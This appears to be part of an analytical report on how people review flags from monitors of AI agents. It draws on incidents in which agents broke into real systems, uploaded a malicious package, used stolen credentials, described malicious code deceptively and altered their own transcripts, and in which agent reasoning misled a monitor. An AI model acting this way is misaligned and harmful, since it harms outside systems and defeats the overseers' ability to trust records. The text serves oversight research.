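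Each reviewer in the example reads 48 flags a day and sees a harmful run every two or three days. That's far more practice than a pipeline controller gets with real leaks. But reviewers who dismiss a harmful run may never find out that they were wrong, so they could learn little from it.

### Who reads the flags

Anthropic runs two monitors, after the fact, over records of its staff's use of its models. A second automated stage removes likely false alarms and passes about 50 runs a week to AI control researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they can't be trusted. At ten minutes per run, this is about one day's reading a week. These researchers are presumably experts in how agents misbehave, but the summary by ai.rud.is doesn't mention any test of how well they read logs or how often two of them agree.

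It's easy to overstate agreement when harmful runs are rare. Suppose two people read the same 2,000 flags and each marks 20 as harmful, but only 10 of those are the same. They agree on 99% of the flags, yet each has dismissed half of those the other marked as harmful. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.5 here, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A developer should report kappa, or at least how many harmful verdicts the two readers share.

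Because people read such a short list, the second stage makes most of the decisions. Reading a random sample of the flags it discards is a weak check. In the worked example, a random sample of 100 of the 2,018 flags has a 41% chance of containing no harmful runs, so finding none among 100 discarded flags would be weak evidence that the second stage had discarded none. Sending known harmful runs through the second stage would be a better test.

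The reviewers and the second stage cannot help with runs that the monitors never examined. Anthropic's monitors check everything in some kinds of traffic and as little as 0.02% in others. According to ai.rud.is, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. If that rate applied to whole runs in the worked example, the monitor would flag one harmful run about every 28 days. If it applied to individual commands, a run of 1,000 commands would have an 86% chance of being checked at least once, but the checked command might look innocent.

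After a serious incident, developers sometimes search much more widely. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests that should have had no connection to the internet. The company had used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some. Staff discovered this in August while gathering transcripts for outside investigators, and a scan of the missed transcripts found another incident.

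Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. At ten minutes each, people would have needed about 192,000 working days to read them. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test, because a search that detected only 47% of such incidents would still have about a 5% chance of finding all four.

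The organisation that holds a record may also differ from the one that needs to read it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times in July 2026, using several models. In ten of the runs, the models took a total of 19 actions against real targets on the internet. Anthropic hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its risk report in August, according to ai.rud.is.

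About 8% of the institute's runs were harmful in this sense, compared with 0.01% in the worked example. The same monitor would have flagged nine of the ten harmful runs and about one of the 112 others, so roughly nine flags in ten would be true. Someone trained only on tests like these might expect most flags to be true, and would then have to adjust to a queue where over 99% are false.

### Explanations that convince and mislead

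A person reading a pump's log can rule out some explanations because water has to obey the laws of physics. No comparable law determines what an agent does after it reads an instruction, so a reviewer has fewer ways to rule out an explanation. The best substitute is to check the agent's effects on other systems. For example, the reviewer can check whether a website received an upload instead of relying on the agent's account.

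Sometimes reviewers have nothing to check. One of Anthropic's agents deleted a large number of computing jobs during work that the company neither logged nor monitored, and staff found out because of the damage. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a record.

Even a complete record can mislead people about why an agent acted. In the most serious of Anthropic's four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public site that programmers install software from, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In its first report, Anthropic suggested that the models had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. The company now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

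Anthropic's researchers tested the explanation by restarting the model from points in the log after changing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If a mistaken belief had been the whole cause, weaker evidence should have changed its behavior more.

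When Anthropic tested its new offline monitors on the incidents, they caught every attack except the one by Mythos 5, whose reasoning led the monitor to judge that nobody was at risk. Training reviewers would not have helped with that attack, because no flag would have reached them. The fix has to come from the monitoring, and Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, did reliably catch the behaviour.

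When a monitor flags something, its written reason may repeat the agent's own account. The reviewer then has one source that looks like two, as with two leak alarms that share a flow meter.

Reviewers might judge a log better if they read its parts in a different order. Anthropic gave separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the commands one at a time, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely than the original to recognise the results as signs of a real system. A human reviewer could read the commands and results first, write down a provisional verdict, and only then read the reasoning. People may not benefit as the copies did, but the method is very easy to try.

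Reviewers should consider the model's written reasoning. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model wrote that it was working around a security check, and a reviewer should take an admission like that very seriously. An innocent explanation is much weaker evidence, because a model may write one whether or not it's the reason for what it did.

A trainer could teach this with pairs of logs that have the same commands and results, one with a reassuring explanation and one without. Trainees should reach the same conclusion about what the agent did in both. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so other developers can use it for practice.

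### METR reads 70,000 messages

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises trying to work out what the agents had done. Two worked for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third came from Redwood Research.

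About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The researchers also had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. A token is a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, so a person reading 250 words a minute needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens. Even if each transcript were a million tokens long, three people reading full time would have needed more than ten years to read them all.

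The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. For each of 12 kinds of behaviour, the agents picked out the relevant entries in every transcript, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. The researchers then read selected passages themselves, but they didn't have time to read all of the agents' analysis, which ran to well over a thousand pages.

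Like someone new to a control room, the researchers had to learn to read the record. They thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects until their third visit, when they learned it was an agent's name. The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but not for individual actions. The researchers estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to check a clock, and compared their estimates with 20 exact times from OpenAI.

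The researchers also had to find out how much of the relevant activity their transcripts left out. The first 285 or so transcripts came from a search for signs of the break-in and contained only about 30% of it. METR discovered this by choosing messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. After OpenAI supplied a broader set, the researchers could identify the likely author of 99 messages out of 100. METR concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity, though a sample of 100 can't rule out a gap of about 5%. A reviewer who sees only flagged runs has the problem METR had at first, because a search for known signs of trouble misses relevant activity that doesn't show them.

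At least 96 transcripts contained commands with false recorded results, because agents had been experimenting with ways to alter the record. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests. An earlier search for deception had missed them, and the later search that found them still missed others. Reviewers of agents' logs therefore need to ask whether the process they are watching could have changed the log, which operators seldom have to consider.

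METR describes several errors by its AI readers. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, yet a second AI reader then suggested that the first might have been too harsh.

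The second AI reader was hardly an independent check, because both readers were based on GPT-5.6 Sol, as were about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found no specific case in which the model lied in its analysis, but isn't confident that it would have noticed one.

Definitions affected the results too. By a strict definition, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria, were around 50%. Human reviewers could differ just as much if they haven't agreed beforehand on what counts as tampering.

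METR thinks that a reasonable human researcher, given similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of the AI readers' errors. This is plausible, but the investigation didn't measure it, and people couldn't have read the whole record in the time available. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation of an incident to take weeks or months. Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks to investigate Anthropic's own four incidents.

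### Does human review give false assurance?

A rule that a person must review an AI system's behaviour can make the system seem safer than it is. In the worked example, a developer can truthfully say that a person reads every flag, yet 7.4 harmful runs still get through each day if reviewers recognise 70% of the harmful runs that reach them, and 3.8 get through if they recognise 90%. The developer might also use the promise of human review to justify deploying a less reliable agent, which would increase the number of harmful runs.

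The rule also makes it easy to blame the wrong person. If a harmful run gets through, the reviewer's name is on the verdict, even though they may have had only ten minutes to judge a run that lasted 30 hours. The developer chose the threshold, the staffing and the time limit, and those choices may explain the mistake better than anything the reviewer did.

People who defend human review can reply that these are arguments against bad review. Johnsen and Park make a related case for "meaningful human control", which they prefer to "human oversight", the term in the EU's AI Act. In their account, control depends on the system's design and staffing and on people's responsibilities, knowledge and training. By this standard, a reviewer who can't stop a run or lacks time to read its log isn't in control, however well trained they are.

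Johnsen and Park also use a standard ranking of safety measures that puts removing a hazard first and training fourth out of five. The incidents at Anthropic fit that ranking. The company thinks the incidents wouldn't have happened if its tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, and checking that connection would have been much easier than training people to spot the attacks in millions of transcripts.

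The criticism is right about any rule that requires a reviewer regardless of what the reviewer can detect. But it doesn't justify doing without human reviewers, because METR's researchers found mistakes that their AI readers had made, and Anthropic's staff found transcripts that an AI search had missed. Developers should trust human review as far as test results justify, and without such tests they have no good basis for claiming that their reviewers make the system safe.

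### What carries over from industry

The arithmetic is the same whether a monitor watches a pipe or an AI agent. Several other lessons from industry have counterparts in the incidents of 2026, but the evidence that training works comes from other jobs.

| Industrial lesson | Evidence from AI monitoring | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A lack of alarms may mean that the alarm system has failed | For eleven months, no flags from Anthropic's contractors reached a reviewer | Carries over |
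| Readers must know what a record leaves out | METR's first transcripts held about 30% of the activity | Carries over |
| Two sources that share an error don't confirm each other | An agent's reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor | Carries over |
| Practice with an unreliable aid makes people check more | None in these cases, only Bahner's experiment with students | Conjecture |
| Varied examples with feedback improve detection | None in these cases, only the trials with airport screeners | Conjecture |
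| Frequent practice keeps a rarely used skill alive | None in these cases | Conjecture |

The conjectures are reasonable, but agents' logs could be harder to learn to read than X-ray images. A bomb still needs its usual parts, whereas a new model may misbehave in ways unlike anything in the course. Developers also replace their models often, so the course's examples may go out of date quickly.

AI developers could test these conjectures more easily than a pipeline company, because they can safely add a harmful run from an old incident to the queue and remove it as soon as the reviewer gives a verdict.

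The 42 reviewers in the worked example would be enough for a trial. The developer could choose 21 at random to take the course first, then mix one planted run a day into each reviewer's usual flags for 30 working days. Each group would judge 630 planted runs. If the course raised detection from 70% to 90%, the trained group would catch about 567 of them and the other group about 441. The developer should also compare how many safe runs each group escalated, and include some planted runs that don't resemble anything in the course. The untrained group could take the course as soon as the trial ended.
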